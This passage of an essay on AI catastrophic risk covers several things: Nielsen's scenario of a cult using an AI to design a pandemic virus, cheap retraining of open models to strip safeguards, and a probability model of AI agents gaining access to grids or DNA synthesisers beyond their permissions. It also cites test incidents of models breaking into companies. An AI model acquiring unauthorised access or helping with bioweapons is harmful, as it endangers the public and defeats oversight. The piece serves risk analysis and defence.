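*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI is adopted slowly where safety is critical but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate how much AI will change the world. The criticism is partly fair, but Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which spread slowly and still changed a great deal.

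Nielsen's answer is more troubling because his scenario doesn't need an AI that seeks power. He assumes a future system that outperforms people at almost everything, and imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking it to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. The AI would only have to supply the capability, because the cultist would provide the labor, money and laboratory. One such cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 members and, according to a historian Nielsen quotes, enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens, largely because it used its weapons badly, and competent advice could have made them much deadlier.

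Good safety habits at the developer may not help much with this. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful to someone making a pandemic virus. Whether a laboratory or a supermarket first trained the model would then matter only if it affected what information the model contained. The best remaining defences would be at the point of access. For instance, firms that make DNA to order can check what customers request. Nielsen calls such institutional defences the best sceptical reply, but doubts that institutions can adapt fast enough if AI improves suddenly.

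Outside limits are vulnerable because the people who control them can remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a company could keep a very capable agent under tight control, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that even superintelligent systems could work safely inside institutions that delegate narrow tasks and review the results. But companies might not keep paying for that review.

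Bales finds in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to gain enormous power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. This partly supports the sceptics, but an AI agent could contribute to 10 million deaths without ruling anyone.

### A model of access

A small calculation shows how the disagreement about later access affects the importance of the sector. Let a be the chance that a system starts with the access it would need to do catastrophic harm, and q the chance that it gains that access later if it didn't start with it. The chance that it has the access at some point is then

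a + (1 − a)q

Suppose a is 0.9 for a grid operator's system and 0.05 for a retailer's. These values are invented, and 0.9 is surely too high for a single operator, whose grid covers only one region.

| q | Grid operator | Retailer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 9.75% | 9.3 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 14.5% | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 52.5% | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 99.5% | 95.25% | 1.04 |

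A routing program or a feed has a q close to 0, so the grid operator's system is 18 times as likely as the retailer's to have the access. The sector hardly matters, however, for an agent that can get into almost any system. People who disagree about whether the sector is decisive or irrelevant may therefore both be reasoning correctly, but about different kinds of AI.

The ratio falls fastest when q is low. A 5% chance of gaining access later halves it, because the retailer's system had so little access at first. At a q of 0.1, about two thirds of the retailer's total comes from access gained later. A regulator who considered only what systems can do on the day they are installed would miss most of the risk from retailers but still catch nearly all of the risk from grids.

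Security therefore also makes more difference at the retailer. If better controls cut q from 0.5 to 0.1, the retailer's figure falls from 52.5% to 14.5%, while the grid operator's falls only from 95% to 91%. The grid operator would do better to reduce a, for example by letting the system advise engineers but not operate the switches.

### What q might be, and what the model leaves out

Nobody has measured q for a real commercial agent. The 2026 incidents in which models got into real companies during tests show that q is above 0 against weakly defended targets, but they are much weaker evidence about a power company's control room. Scores on hacking tests such as ExploitBench don't establish q either, because they don't account for defenders who notice an intruder and disconnect it. A useful test would give agents the ordinary permissions of, say, a purchasing department and count how often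 they reached a well-defended copy of a critical system before someone stopped them.

The value of q also depends on how long people take to react. If an agent has a 5% chance each month of getting the access it lacks, q is 0.05 for a company that catches the problem within a month and about 0.46 for one that takes a year. So q depends partly on the company, and the model is wrong to use the same value for both businesses. The retailer's q could be higher if its monitoring is poor, or lower if its systems are not connected to anything important.

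A system can also have some kinds of access and lack others. The switches of a regional grid, a DNA synthesiser and a bank's payment system would each allow a different kind of harm, and misusing most of them alone would kill far fewer than 10 million people. To kill that many, an agent might need access to several of them in many countries.

The risk also depends on how likely a system is to misuse its access. Suppose q is 0.95, so that the two businesses' systems are almost equally likely to have the access. If 1% of the grid operator's systems with access would misuse it, and 3% of the retailer's would because the retailer tests them less thoroughly, then the retailer's system is nearly three times as dangerous. Sector would then matter because of differences in supervision, and in the opposite direction from what most people would expect.

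The calculation also covers only one system at a time, and there are many more shops than grids. Suppose a country had 1,000 retail agents and 10 grid agents. On these invented figures, 50 retail agents and 9 grid agents would have the access even with q at 0. Those 50 would be a much bigger worry if they all ran on the same model.
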